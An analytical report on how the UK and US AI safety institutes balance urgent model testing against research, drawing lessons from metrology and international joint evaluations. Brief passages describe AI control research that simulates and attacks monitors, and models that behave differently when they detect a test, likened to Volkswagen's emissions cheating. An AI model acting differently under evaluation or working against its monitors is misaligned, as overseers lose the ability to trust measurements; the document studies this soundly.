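Some jobs also require security clearance. The middle levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who has just arrived from abroad may therefore be able to work on methods but not on secret tests. This is inconvenient for the institute, but it also means that the researcher can't be moved from methods work to a classified emergency.

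### Who does the urgent tests

UK AISI has separate research and evaluation teams, but until August 2026 one deputy director, Nate Burnikell, led teams of both kinds. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he also set the research strategy. A manager in that position can refuse to lend a researcher to an urgent test, or agree quickly without asking another department.

New staff on the Cyber Evaluations Team help both to create new kinds of hacking test and to evaluate models "as they are released". Their duties may include designing capture-the-flag tasks, coordinating experts who probe a model, and writing research papers. So when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the people best able to test it were presumably already busy developing something else.

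The Human Influence team, which studies how AI systems change people's attitudes and behaviour, is less exposed to urgent requests from ministers. According to Jobs Radar, many of its projects are careful experiments on people, including randomised controlled trials. Such a trial cannot produce results in a week, so ministers have less reason to ask for one at short notice.

CAISI has less room for this kind of separation. It has strong researchers, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. But with only a few dozen people to cover hacking, biology, safeguards and Chinese models, it can hardly keep a separate group free for methods, so many of them probably work on methods as well.

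Urgent requests reach senior researchers too. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for UK AISI and became its chief scientist, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that within days of arriving he had to check the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. At first, about 80 percent of his technical advising was on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the time he announced his departure in 2026, about 80 percent was broad advice across most of the institute's research teams.

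Irving's account shows that his time became more divided, but much of the advice was itself about research, and he counts meetings with civil servants, lawyers and policy experts among his favourite experiences there. The account would be stronger evidence that the government gradually absorbed him if his research had stopped.

Irving also gives an example of research that no urgent request would have produced. When UK AISI began to study AI control, which means keeping a model in check even if it works against its overseers, no developer had such defences to test, so researchers had to simulate them and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind, but a team that had waited for real defences to test would have started much later.

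The institute's hiring criteria might have ruled this project out. It wants staff who "track what moves decisions and drop work that doesn't", and research on defences that nobody used influenced few decisions. On the same page, the institute offers staff freedom to pursue "research bets". These aims will sometimes conflict, and a manager has to decide which one applies and for how long.

### An invented team of twenty

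An invented example shows how much research time urgent tests can take. A team of 20 people who each work 45 weeks a year, after holidays, has 900 person-weeks. Each urgent test takes six people three weeks, or 18 person-weeks.

| Urgent tests a year | Person-weeks spent on them | Share of the team's time left | Weeks left for each specialist, if the same six do every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72 | 92% | 33 |
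| 8 | 144 | 84% | 21 |
| 12 | 216 | 76% | 9 |

According to the third column, the team can triple its urgent work and still have three quarters of its time for research and everything else. But if only six people know the hacking tests well enough to run them, as in the last column, the same increase cuts their research time from 33 weeks to nine. Those six are probably also the best people to improve the tests.

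Even nine weeks for research is optimistic. If each specialist needs another week after every test to answer questions and get back into the interrupted work, twelve tests take 48 weeks, which is longer than the working year.

Requests also arrive at irregular times, so tests sometimes overlap. If the timing is random, two or more tests run at once about 3 percent of the time with four requests a year, and about 19 percent of the time with twelve. When two tests overlap, the team needs twelve people at once and has to take six of them from other work.

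Twelve tests a year is realistic. By March 2026, 28 months after its founding, UK AISI had tested more than 30 models, or about 13 a year, though some of these tests must have been lighter than the hypothetical ones. CAISI, a much smaller body, tested at least six models between May and September.

### CAISI's directors in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI. The White House removed him four days into the job, Transformer reports. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, says this happened after officials realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology.

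*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's milder version, in which Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose somebody else. Most people are still onboarding on their fourth day in a government job, so the two accounts differ mainly over who made the decision.

The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Collins (2026) reports in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that Fall resigned in July after about three months and that nobody gave a reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director of CAISI while still running NIST. In November CAISI still had no permanent head.

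Testing continued through these changes. News of Fall's resignation broke on 20 July, midway between the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments, and the GLM-5.3 assessment followed under the acting director.

What happened to the research is less clear. CAISI could start revising its draft benchmark guide in April, just as the changes of director began. The lack of a settled director may have delayed the final version, but so may the summer's tests, which needed some of the same expertise. The Associated Press also mentions staff departures but gives no numbers. In a centre this size, losing three or four people might have left a project without its author.

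CAISI has also had little standing in the government. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* notes that the White House did not name it among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Fall seems to have still been in charge when the White House announced the project, so the vacancy probably isn't the reason. Still, a permanent director would have more time than Raman, who has all of NIST to run, to argue for a place in such projects or to tell a White House office that a deadline is too short. But as the head of a measurement institute, Raman may care more than most political appointees about finishing a guide to measurement.

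### The British reorganisation

UK AISI has also had three directors since the summer of 2025, so turnover at the top alone does not explain why it does better than CAISI. Its handovers were smoother, though, and none of the three had to leave because of a former employer. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, moved up to run AI policy in the parent department, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. His interim successor, Adam Beaumont, went back to GCHQ in August 2026. Henry de Zoete, who had helped set up the institute, then took over, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

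The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, caused the larger disruption when he broke up the science department in July. According to the *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, published on 22 July, the government moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It also created an AI taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The move brings the testers even closer to the prime minister and will probably bring them more urgent requests.

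Such moves are expensive. Dunlop's article for the Institute for Government, *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, lists the costs of new computer systems, lost productivity and aligning civil servants' salaries. Salaries could be a sensitive matter for UK AISI because its allowances fall outside the normal pay framework for government technologists. Half of a researcher's pay would be at risk if the Cabinet Office brought those allowances into line, though there is no sign that it plans to.

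Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models" (Computer Weekly). So far the institutes have kept up their rapid testing. They published their Kimi K3 assessment in the same week in July that CAISI's director resigned and the British government announced the break-up of UK AISI's parent department.

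But they ran that assessment with tests they had built earlier. Any damage to research would appear later, when new tests were missing because nobody had time to build them. The Business and Trade Committee complained about a slow reply that offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. This might be a sign that staff were overstretched, or that an email went unanswered in a department that was closing.

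### Ways to protect research time

The cheapest remedy is to keep some staff off urgent tests entirely. If the hypothetical team reserves six of its 20 people, it has 270 person-weeks a year for research, however many requests arrive. The other 14 can run two tests at once but not three. With twelve requests a year arriving at random, three or more tests would be needed at once about 5 percent of the time, so officials would occasionally have to wait.

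A reserved group can lose touch with the problems testers face, as may have happened with some of UK AISI's statistical work. The reservation also works only if someone senior is willing to refuse a minister, and an acting director with another full-time job is not in a strong position to do that.

Contractors can help when requests pile up. If they filled half the places on every test, the hypothetical team would free up 108 person-weeks a year at twelve requests, minus the time its staff spent supervising them. They suit expert red teaming best, because an experienced hacker can start probing a model without first learning the institute's software. UK AISI's cyber researchers may already coordinate outside experts for this. But contractors may need security clearance, and hiring them means more people know the secret tasks. A testing firm that sells its services to developers also has a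 reason to avoid upsetting those developers.

Rotation brings in people for longer. Civil servants can join UK AISI on loan, and staff of some other public bodies can come on secondment. The British and American governments also agreed in September 2025 to exchange staff between their institutes. A university researcher who spent a year at either institute could bring new statistical methods and go home with better research questions. But they may spend the first months on vetting and training, and the last months preparing for their next job.

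The team can also rotate its own staff. If all 20 people took turns at the twelve tests, each would spend about 11 weeks on them, compared with 36 weeks for each of the six specialists. Everyone would have to learn to run the tests, and some would run them less well. Rotation is probably worthwhile for routine automated tests, but less so for a strange result like GLM-5.3's first score in Japan, where the testers needed to know the software well enough to suspect it.

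More money would make all of this easier, and Obernolte's bill would double CAISI's appropriation. The extra money would not help immediately, because testing bodies have to find people good enough to hire, and the specialists who would train them are busy with tests. Peter Wallich, the former UK AISI adviser, now works on relaunching a fellowship that prepares people for AI safety research. He points out in GovInsider that public bodies are adding safety staff more slowly than private AI research is growing.

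### Staff who come from developers

Many of the best testers learned their skills at the companies whose models they now test. UK AISI's website highlights its leaders' experience at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This experience improves the tests because someone who has trained a large model knows which settings bring out its abilities. But former employees may still own shares in the company, have friends there or hope to go back. Neither of UK AISI's two advertisements mentions shares in AI companies, though contracts or the Civil Service Code may cover them.

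Excluding everyone with such a background would be crude, and the removal of Burns is a poor model for it. By most accounts, the objection to him was about Anthropic's quarrel with the administration, and no report suggests that anyone examined whether he would be lenient. CAISI lost a director whom Transformer describes as highly respected.

Recusal, where staff take no part in testing a former employer's model, is more precise but hard for a small team. If three of six specialists used to work for the same company, half the team would have to sit out whenever that company released a model. The body could instead let them run the tests and have somebody else approve the conclusions, so the team would lose less of their time.

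Working at an AI company can bias people's views, as money can. Irving writes that when he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames it partly on his "AI lab blinders". A rule about shares would not have changed his mind, but working with people from universities and measurement laboratories might have done so sooner.

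People also move from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, questioned his position in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts of interest are too serious for recusal to resolve.

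The question about information is even more pressing for a body that tests models for the government, which ARIA does not. A developer that hired one of PortBench's creators could train its next model for that kind of task without seeing a leaked file. CAISI would then have to replace the benchmark or trust that person to keep what they know confidential.

A testing body could require departing staff to wait, say, a year before joining a developer, by which time many of the tests they know would be out of date. But few researchers will take a two-year government job that bars them from their most likely next employer for a year afterwards, unless somebody pays them to wait. Paying a departing Level 5 researcher at UK AISI for that year would cost at least £105,000, about the same as hiring another researcher.

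## How metrology institutes keep measurements comparable

A test that only a few people can run loses much of its value when they leave. Metrology, the science of measurement, has long tried to make results independent of the people who produce them. Each large country has a national institute for this. The United States has NIST, which houses CAISI; Britain has the National Physical Laboratory (NPL); and Germany has the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB).

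All three sell measurements to customers and also research better ways to measure. NIST, for example, sells jars of peanut butter whose nutrients it has measured very carefully, so that a food laboratory can check its own instruments.

Doing one of the two jobs has sometimes helped with the other. In the 1890s, physicists at PTB's predecessor in Berlin measured the radiation from glowing cavities, partly because the German lighting industry wanted a reliable standard of brightness. In 1900, Max Planck found an equation that fitted their results, which led to quantum theory. But those physicists did not have to produce answers within days.

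### Traceability and uncertainty budgets

A measurement is traceable if an unbroken chain of comparisons connects it to a shared definition. For example, an inspector checks a shop's scale with a set of weights. A calibration laboratory has compared those weights with more accurate ones, which a national institute has compared with its own realisation of the kilogram.

Every link adds some error, so each laboratory keeps an uncertainty budget, which lists everything that could make the result wrong and how much each item contributes. If the contributions are independent, the laboratory squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. Suppose the reference weight contributes 0.03 milligrams, the balance 0.02 and the air's buoyancy 0.02. The combined standard uncertainty is √(0.03² + 0.02² + 0.02²), or about 0.04 milligrams, and a 95 percent interval extends twice that far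 on either side of the result.

Laboratories estimate some sources of uncertainty from repeated measurements, but have to judge others from experience, such as how wrong the room's thermometer might be. AI testers usually report only the uncertainty they can estimate from repeated measurements. CAISI's intervals for DeepSeek V4, for example, did not cover the choice of benchmarks.

### Checking one institute against another

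A laboratory can also unknowingly leave a source of error out of its uncertainty budget. The best way to find out is for several institutes to measure the same thing and compare the results. Metrologists call the most important of these exercises key comparisons.

The rules come from an arrangement that the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) set up on 14 October 1999. *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA)*, from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), describes it as the framework in which metrology institutes show that their standards are equivalent. Its practical aim is to support trade and regulation, according to *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, a page from AIST, the research organisation that includes Japan's metrology institute. For example, if a German regulator accepts a Japanese calibration certificate, the measurement does not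 have to be repeated.

Since May 2019, for example, the kilogram has been defined by the Planck constant, a fixed number from quantum physics, instead of by a metal cylinder in a vault. Seven institutes, including NIST, PTB and BIPM, then compared their realisations of the new kilogram. Some used a Kibble balance, which Bryan Kibble proposed at NPL in 1975 and which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force. Others calculated the number of atoms in a silicon sphere.

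The weighted average of their results became the reference value. It was about 0.019 milligrams below the value based on the old cylinder, with a standard uncertainty of about 0.0075 milligrams. An institute that did not contribute to the average agrees with it if

|x − r| ≤ 2√(u² + v²),

where x is the institute's result, u is its stated standard uncertainty, r is the reference value and v is the reference value's uncertainty.

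Suppose such an institute gets a result 0.060 milligrams below the old value, so it differs from the reference by 0.041 milligrams. Whether it passes depends on the uncertainty it stated. With an uncertainty of 0.030 milligrams, the limit is 0.062 and it passes, but with 0.012, the limit is 0.028 and it fails.

Independent realisations of the kilogram did not agree as closely as their stated uncertainties implied. Until they do, metrology institutes calibrate weights from a shared consensus value. The first consensus value took effect in February 2021, with a standard uncertainty of 0.020 milligrams, well over twice that of the 2019 reference value.

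The organisers also try to stop participants from adjusting their results to match everyone else's. If a result looks odd, they ask the institute to check its arithmetic, but they don't tell it the size or direction of the discrepancy.

These comparisons support a public list of what each institute can measure and how precisely. Experts from other institutes review each entry, and BIPM makes the entries and the comparison results freely available in *The CIPM MRA database (KCDB)*. By 2016 the database held almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 entries (Working Group on the CIPM MRA Review, *Recommendations from the Working Group*, 2016).

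The review takes time, and NIST's archived page *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement* warns that NIST can sometimes measure more precisely than its listed entries suggest, because new entries take a while to appear. The delay hardly matters for weights, but a list of which AI abilities each institute can test would go out of date much faster.

### Who measures and who decides

Metrology institutes and commercial laboratories also follow ISO/IEC 17025, a common standard for how laboratories should work. It requires them to keep looking for risks to their impartiality, including commercial and financial pressure, and to show how they reduce those risks. CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House is the kind of risk a laboratory would have to document and address.

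A laboratory that changes a report after issuing it must identify the changes, which NIST did not do when it updated the assessment of Kimi K3 in August.

The standard allows laboratories to draw conclusions, but if a customer wants to know whether a product passes, the laboratory must agree with the customer on a rule for deciding, including how to treat the uncertainty. Suppose the legal limit for lead in a food is 10 units, and the laboratory measures 9.8 with an interval of plus or minus 0.5. The food passes if only the measured value must be below the limit but fails if the whole interval must be, and more careful measurement can't determine which rule to use.

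Usually the institute supplies the measurement and a regulator or buyer draws the conclusion. One exception is in Germany, where PTB approves new types of gambling machine before anyone can install them, which requires checking their software. But the government set the limits on stakes and losses, so PTB's engineers don't have to decide how much a gambler may lose in an hour.

AI testing bodies have no such limits to apply. CAISI's 2025 announcement on DeepSeek had "shortcomings and risks" in its title, and nobody had defined in advance what would count as either.

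### Face recognition and the AI Technology Evaluation

NIST applies the metrology model to software. It has tested face-recognition programs since 2000, and continuously since 2017. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the developers have never seen. It then publishes the error rates of each named version.

The two most important errors are false matches, where the program matches photographs of two different people, and false non-matches, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Making the program stricter reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so NIST reports both and lets the buyer choose the balance between them.

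A face recognition program with a false match rate of one in 100,000 would be fine for unlocking a phone. If the police used it to compare a photograph with ten million others, they would get about 100 false matches. NIST therefore can't say whether the program is good without knowing how the buyer will use it.

NIST has published uncomfortable results despite this restraint. In December 2019 it reported on 189 programs from 99 developers, using about 18 million photographs. Many programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some ethnic groups as for others. NIST did not recommend banning any of them, but campaigners, companies and legislators could use the numbers.

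The AI Technology Evaluation, a hidden-data programme that NIST launched in July 2026, follows the same approach. In its first three tasks, AI models analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026).

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) promises a public leaderboard that lists each model by name with its scores and their uncertainty. NIST will test models in the order it receives them, as capacity allows. This queue protects staff from urgent requests, but it would not help a minister who needs results for a particular model this week.

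The programme is also still tiny. It started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests but has given no date. Face-recognition companies submit their software to NIST because buyers look at its results. Developers of the most advanced AI models have less reason to submit theirs, since customers already buy their products.

NIST is trying another approach in a draft guide from August. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the guide's four-stage method, which organisations can use to build tests for their own needs. A hospital would probably learn more from such a test than from a general leaderboard. But two hospitals that each build their own test can't compare their scores, so this approach loses some of the comparability that metrology exists to provide.

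### The first joint test

AI's closest equivalent to a key comparison comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024. Its ten members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B.

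On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the American institute got 96.4 percent, plus or minus 0.5, and the British institute got 94.8, plus or minus 0.6. Singapore got 89.9. The three then shared their code and logs and found they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

The published margins match the standard errors for the benchmark's 1,319 problems, so the rule for key comparisons applies fairly well here. Singapore's first score would have had a standard error of about 0.8. It differed from the American score by 6.5 points, far exceeding the limit of 2√(0.8² + 0.5²), or 1.9, but its corrected score passes easily.

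The British and American scores still differ by 1.6 points, which is about the limit. They agree less well than this suggests, because both institutes gave the same problems to the same model. An unusually easy set would have raised both scores, so it can't explain the gap.

Singapore corrected its score after seeing the others, which a key comparison would not normally allow. The correction was probably right, since the institutes found specific faults. But the scores' new agreement would be stronger evidence if Singapore had found the faults without knowing which way its score should move.

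The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. Here the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. Britain scored 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States, which spent the most effort on its prompt, 82.7.

These three scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, more than ten times the largest margin any institute published for the benchmark. Anyone who saw only one score would therefore have been much too confident in it. An uncertainty budget with 0.4 points for the questions and 4.7 for the prompt comes to 4.7 in total, so adding more questions would have reduced the uncertainty very little. The prompts differed on purpose, and institutes trying to agree would presumably have produced closer scores.

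The institutes chose GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 to practise working together, accepting that both were probably too easy for current models. In a few weeks of work, they found two problems that none of them would easily have found alone.

### The second and third exercises

Later exercises were larger but less like key comparisons.

| Exercise | What it tested | Who ran the models | Largest published disagreement |
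|---|---|---|---|
| First, late 2024 | One model on mathematics, reading and knowledge in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore | 9.4 points between institutes (reading) |
| Second, early 2025 | Two models on harmful requests in ten languages, and one of them on hacking | Singapore and Britain, with extra runs by Australia and Japan | 18.9 percent of answers, between the automated judge and people (Japanese) |
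| Third, 2025 | Two models on fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and two others on hacking | Singapore, Britain, Australia and the EU, with variations by France and South Korea | Up to 41 percent of tasks, between an automated judge and people |

In the second exercise, Singapore ran the language tests, and members who spoke each language checked the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety in most languages was slightly worse than in English, within about 10 to 15 percent. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Chinese and Japanese on different computer set-ups, but the report doesn't compare their scores with Singapore's. The institutes instead published the disagreement between people and the language model that served as an automated judge.

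In Japan's test, people found 81 of one model's 400 answers to a set of risky questions unacceptable, and the judge caught only 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. The judge never rejected an answer that people accepted, so all its errors made the models look safer. Using the judge alone, Japan would have reported that 10 and 3 percent of the models' answers were unacceptable, compared with 20 and 7.5 percent when people judged them.

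A metrologist would call this a bias and correct for it. But the correction has to be measured for each language, and perhaps for each model, because the judge caught half of one model's bad answers and about a third of the other's. (With only 30 bad answers from the second model, that difference may be luck.)

The human labels were not perfect either. Japan's annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have influenced their labels. The organisers of the third exercise moved those verdicts off the main annotation sheet, so the network seems to learn from one exercise to the next.

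The network also saved time by agreeing on prompts and software beforehand. For the hacking tests, Britain ran Mistral Large in its Inspect framework, and the other members read the logs with the same tool. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this made the review faster than in the first exercise. But because only one institute ran the tests, the network couldn't check whether another would have got the same result.

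The third exercise tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that judging agents was harder than judging answers. One automated judge's verdicts differed from people's on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's differed on 23 to 41 percent. In one task, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

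There were 156 tasks in each language, and each model tried them once. At the better model's average pass rate of 46 percent, this gives a standard error of about four points, so small differences between languages could easily be due to chance. The institutes therefore put more weight on the patterns in the agents' behaviour.

The hacking part of the exercise came closest to a true comparison. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office first ran the same baseline tests to make sure their set-ups were consistent, and then each varied different settings. They analysed the results with UK AISI's HiBayES method. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect, while the choice of benchmark had the largest effect.

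Reading the logs revealed faults in the tests. A search for error messages suggested that problems with the test environment affected 40 percent of one model's failures and 13 percent of the other's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions gave the name of a file as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py".

The report's detailed analysis also found that Model E got worse when the testers increased the randomness of its output and that Model F did not, but the list of key findings swaps the two. An outside reviewer would probably have caught this. Outsiders also can't repeat the tests exactly, because the report doesn't name the models. More importantly, it breaks down the main hacking results by model, benchmark and setting, but not by institute, so readers can't see how closely the three baselines agreed.

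*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Adan and colleagues point out that the two countries may have chosen not to, and that the reports may leave out some of what they did.

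They are concerned with power, but the same facts matter for measurement. In a key comparison, every participant makes its own measurement so that a mistake by the leading institute doesn't appear in everyone's results. Dividing the work saves money and lets native speakers check the answers, but it tests the leader's method more than it tests whether the institutes agree. The UK-US assessment of Kimi K3 has the same weakness, since the two institutes published one joint set of results.

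### The shared guide

In late 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It completed its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide is for outside testers who use existing benchmarks.

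Much of the guide's advice closely resembles the lessons of the joint exercises. Testers should score every model's answers the same way, but they may need different prompts to bring out what each model can do. They should keep full logs, report uncertainty, check automated judges against people, and compare early results with the developer's own scores in case the model is running badly. The guide also calls preregistration best practice.

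The guide suggests using 70 to 80 percent of a benchmark's items to tune prompts and settings, and keeping the rest for the final score. This rule of thumb works poorly for small benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking tasks, so only 8 to 12 would be left for the final score. If a model solves half of ten tasks, the standard error is 16 percentage points. Testers with small benchmarks should instead follow the guide's footnote that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage.

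The guide leaves out agents, safeguards, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. Leaving interpretation to others is usual in metrology. But ministers asked about agents and safeguards in 2026, and so far the institutes have agreed on methods mainly for the easier tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give agents particular attention next. The guide also refers readers to NIST's unfinished AI 800-2 for many details.

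### Where the parallel fails

AI capability has no unit of measurement. A CAISI ability score of 800 points has meaning only in relation to the tasks and models that CAISI chose. No chain of comparisons connects the score to a definition that another country could put into practice independently.

Metrologists have dealt with a similar problem in measuring the hardness of steel, which also has no natural unit. In the common Rockwell C test, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a fixed force, and every two micrometres of depth lowers the score by one point. Hardness on this scale is whatever the procedure measures, but institutes can still compare their results because they all follow the same procedure.

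Chemical measurements were also inconsistent at first. In the early 1900s, American foundries and their customers could analyse the same iron and get different answers. NIST's predecessor started distributing samples of iron of known composition, which laboratories could analyse to check whether they got the right answer.

An open-weight model could serve as a reference sample, and is in one way better than iron or a metal kilogram, because every copy is identical and never wears out. Each institute could rerun the same older model whenever it changed its software, and investigate if the score changed.

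But this check would miss some serious faults. Japan's faulty set-up for ExploitBench lowered the older GLM-5.2's score by only about a sixth, but GLM-5.3's by more than nine tenths. Someone checking the set-up with only the older model might well have approved it. Chemists face a similar problem when a method that works for iron fails for blood, so they prepare different reference samples for different materials. AI testers would find this harder, because their sample would need to resemble a model nobody has seen yet.

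Engineers also have decades of experience with how steel of a given hardness behaves in a machine, but there is no similar experience with hacking scores. A fixed procedure can make hacking scores comparable between institutes, but it can't show that a higher score means more danger to a hospital.

Unlike the standards used to weigh objects, test items become less useful when they leak, because models can be trained on them. NIST prevents such leaks in face recognition testing by keeping both the photographs and the software on its own computers. It could do the same for open-weight models, but not for closed models that stay on their developers' servers.

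A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In the third exercise, an agent completed a fake identity application and added a warning to use "such simulations responsibly". The problem predates AI. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it, until American regulators exposed the cheating in 2015. European regulators then relied more on tests on real roads. A hacking test under realistic conditions is much harder to arrange, because a realistic target would be an actual company.

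Speed is a harder problem than any of these except validity. A key comparison often takes years, and Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 after two months. Software testers deal with new versions by attaching each result to one version. NIST and its Canadian partner do this when they validate encryption software for the US government, and a changed product may need a new validation. But the wait for validation has at times been longer than a year, so government buyers have had to choose between an old certified version and a new uncertified one.

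Encryption companies wait for certification because federal agencies normally can't buy their products without it. AI developers have no similar reason to wait, or even to apply. The 1999 arrangement works for much the same reason, since an institute's measurements are more useful when foreign regulators accept them. If Britain and the United States recognised each other's AI tests, UK AISI would have lost less when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the institute first. But Britain would first need to see how CAISI tests, and CAISI would need to show that its results agree with somebody else's.

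## When a measurement institute had to give a verdict

NIST, called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, could not always leave the conclusion to a regulator or buyer. It had to say whether a battery additive worked, whether a random-number generator was fit to protect secrets, and why three skyscrapers in New York collapsed. Its director briefly lost his job over the battery test, the random-number generator damaged its reputation abroad, and some people still reject its account of the skyscrapers.

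### The battery additive

AD-X2 was a powder for car batteries. If a lead-acid battery stands discharged for a long time, fine crystals of lead sulphate on its plates grow into a hard mass, and the battery delivers little current. Jess Ritchie, who sold the powder from Oakland, California, claimed it would return about 70 percent of such batteries to service.

NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the institute's own history, gives a detailed but hardly neutral account of the dispute. The Bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 and never found one that helped. Its chemists found that AD-X2 was mostly magnesium sulphate and sodium sulphate, two common salts that had no useful effect in earlier tests. But Ritchie had many satisfied customers, including experienced battery technicians.

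Both the customers and the chemists could be right about what they saw. Ritchie told customers to charge their batteries slowly, over several cycles, and this alone revives some dead batteries. Suppose slow charging revives 70 out of 100. A garage owner who also adds the powder to all 100 will still revive about 70, and will sincerely recommend it. Only a comparison with untreated batteries can show that the powder did nothing.

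The Federal Trade Commission needed the Bureau to tell it whether Ritchie's advertisements were false, and the Post Office wanted an answer because it suspected mail fraud. Ritchie wanted the Bureau to exempt AD-X2 from its general warning about additives. He got his distributors to write to their senators, and 28 senators wrote to the Bureau in the second half of 1951.

The Bureau's policy was not to name commercial products in public, but in 1950 it made itself easier to attack by letting the National Better Business Bureau, a private group that campaigned against battery additives, publish a statement naming AD-X2. NIST's chapter describes this exception but still concludes that the Bureau followed its policy throughout. Newsweek and several trade magazines took Ritchie's side, and his sales soared for a while.

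In May 1952 Allen Astin, the Bureau's new director, tried to settle the matter with a test that Ritchie had helped to design. Half the batteries got the additive, and only Astin knew which. Afterwards a panel that included Ritchie's own people inspected the plates of five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. Sorting all ten correctly would have been strong evidence for AD-X2, since the chance of doing so by luck is 1 in 252. The panel's failure doesn't rule out a small effect.

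The test's weak point was a rule about water. Ritchie wanted the testers to replace some acid with water whenever the liquid in a battery became denser than a set limit. The additive itself made the liquid slightly denser, so treated batteries might have received extra water, which would have spoiled the comparison. Astin believed the two sides had agreed to raise the limit a few days before the test, but nobody put it in writing. When the Bureau reported in July that AD-X2 had no benefit, Ritchie denied agreeing to the change and called it a "ruinous deviation". A written agreement would have given the senators less to argue about, but it might not have satisfied Ritchie, who also listed nine other departures from his procedure.

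The Senate's small business committee asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to run its own tests. In December the committee's staff announced the results in a press release, in which Ritchie's scientific consultant wrote that they gave "complete support" to Ritchie's claims. MIT had drawn no conclusion about the powder's value. The press release omitted a comment by one of the MIT scientists, who could not connect the effects with any benefit in normal use. The Bureau repeated the experiments within eight weeks and confirmed one of the eight findings, that treated batteries formed smaller bubbles while charging. This happened only in acid much weaker than a working car battery contains.

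### Astin's dismissal and return

Sinclair Weeks became commerce secretary in January 1953 and soon took Ritchie's side. On 4 March his assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, ordered the Bureau to stop giving the public information about battery additives. On 24 March Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted him to resign. Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau's scientists were not "sufficiently objective" because they ignored "the play of the market place". He was treating customers' satisfaction as evidence that could outweigh a controlled test.

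Scientists protested. On 3 April staff arriving for work found two dozen carnations at the gates, with a card in memory of Astin and the Bureau's traditions, according to History Today's *AD-X2*. As many as 400 employees threatened to leave, and the head of the Bureau's weapons work warned that losing staff would set back the guided missile programme. Weeks also needed the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests, and its president refused to organise a review unless Astin stayed for the time being. Weeks gave in on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect. In August he reinstated Astin permanently, after the Bureau's visiting committee of outside scientists unanimously urged him to.

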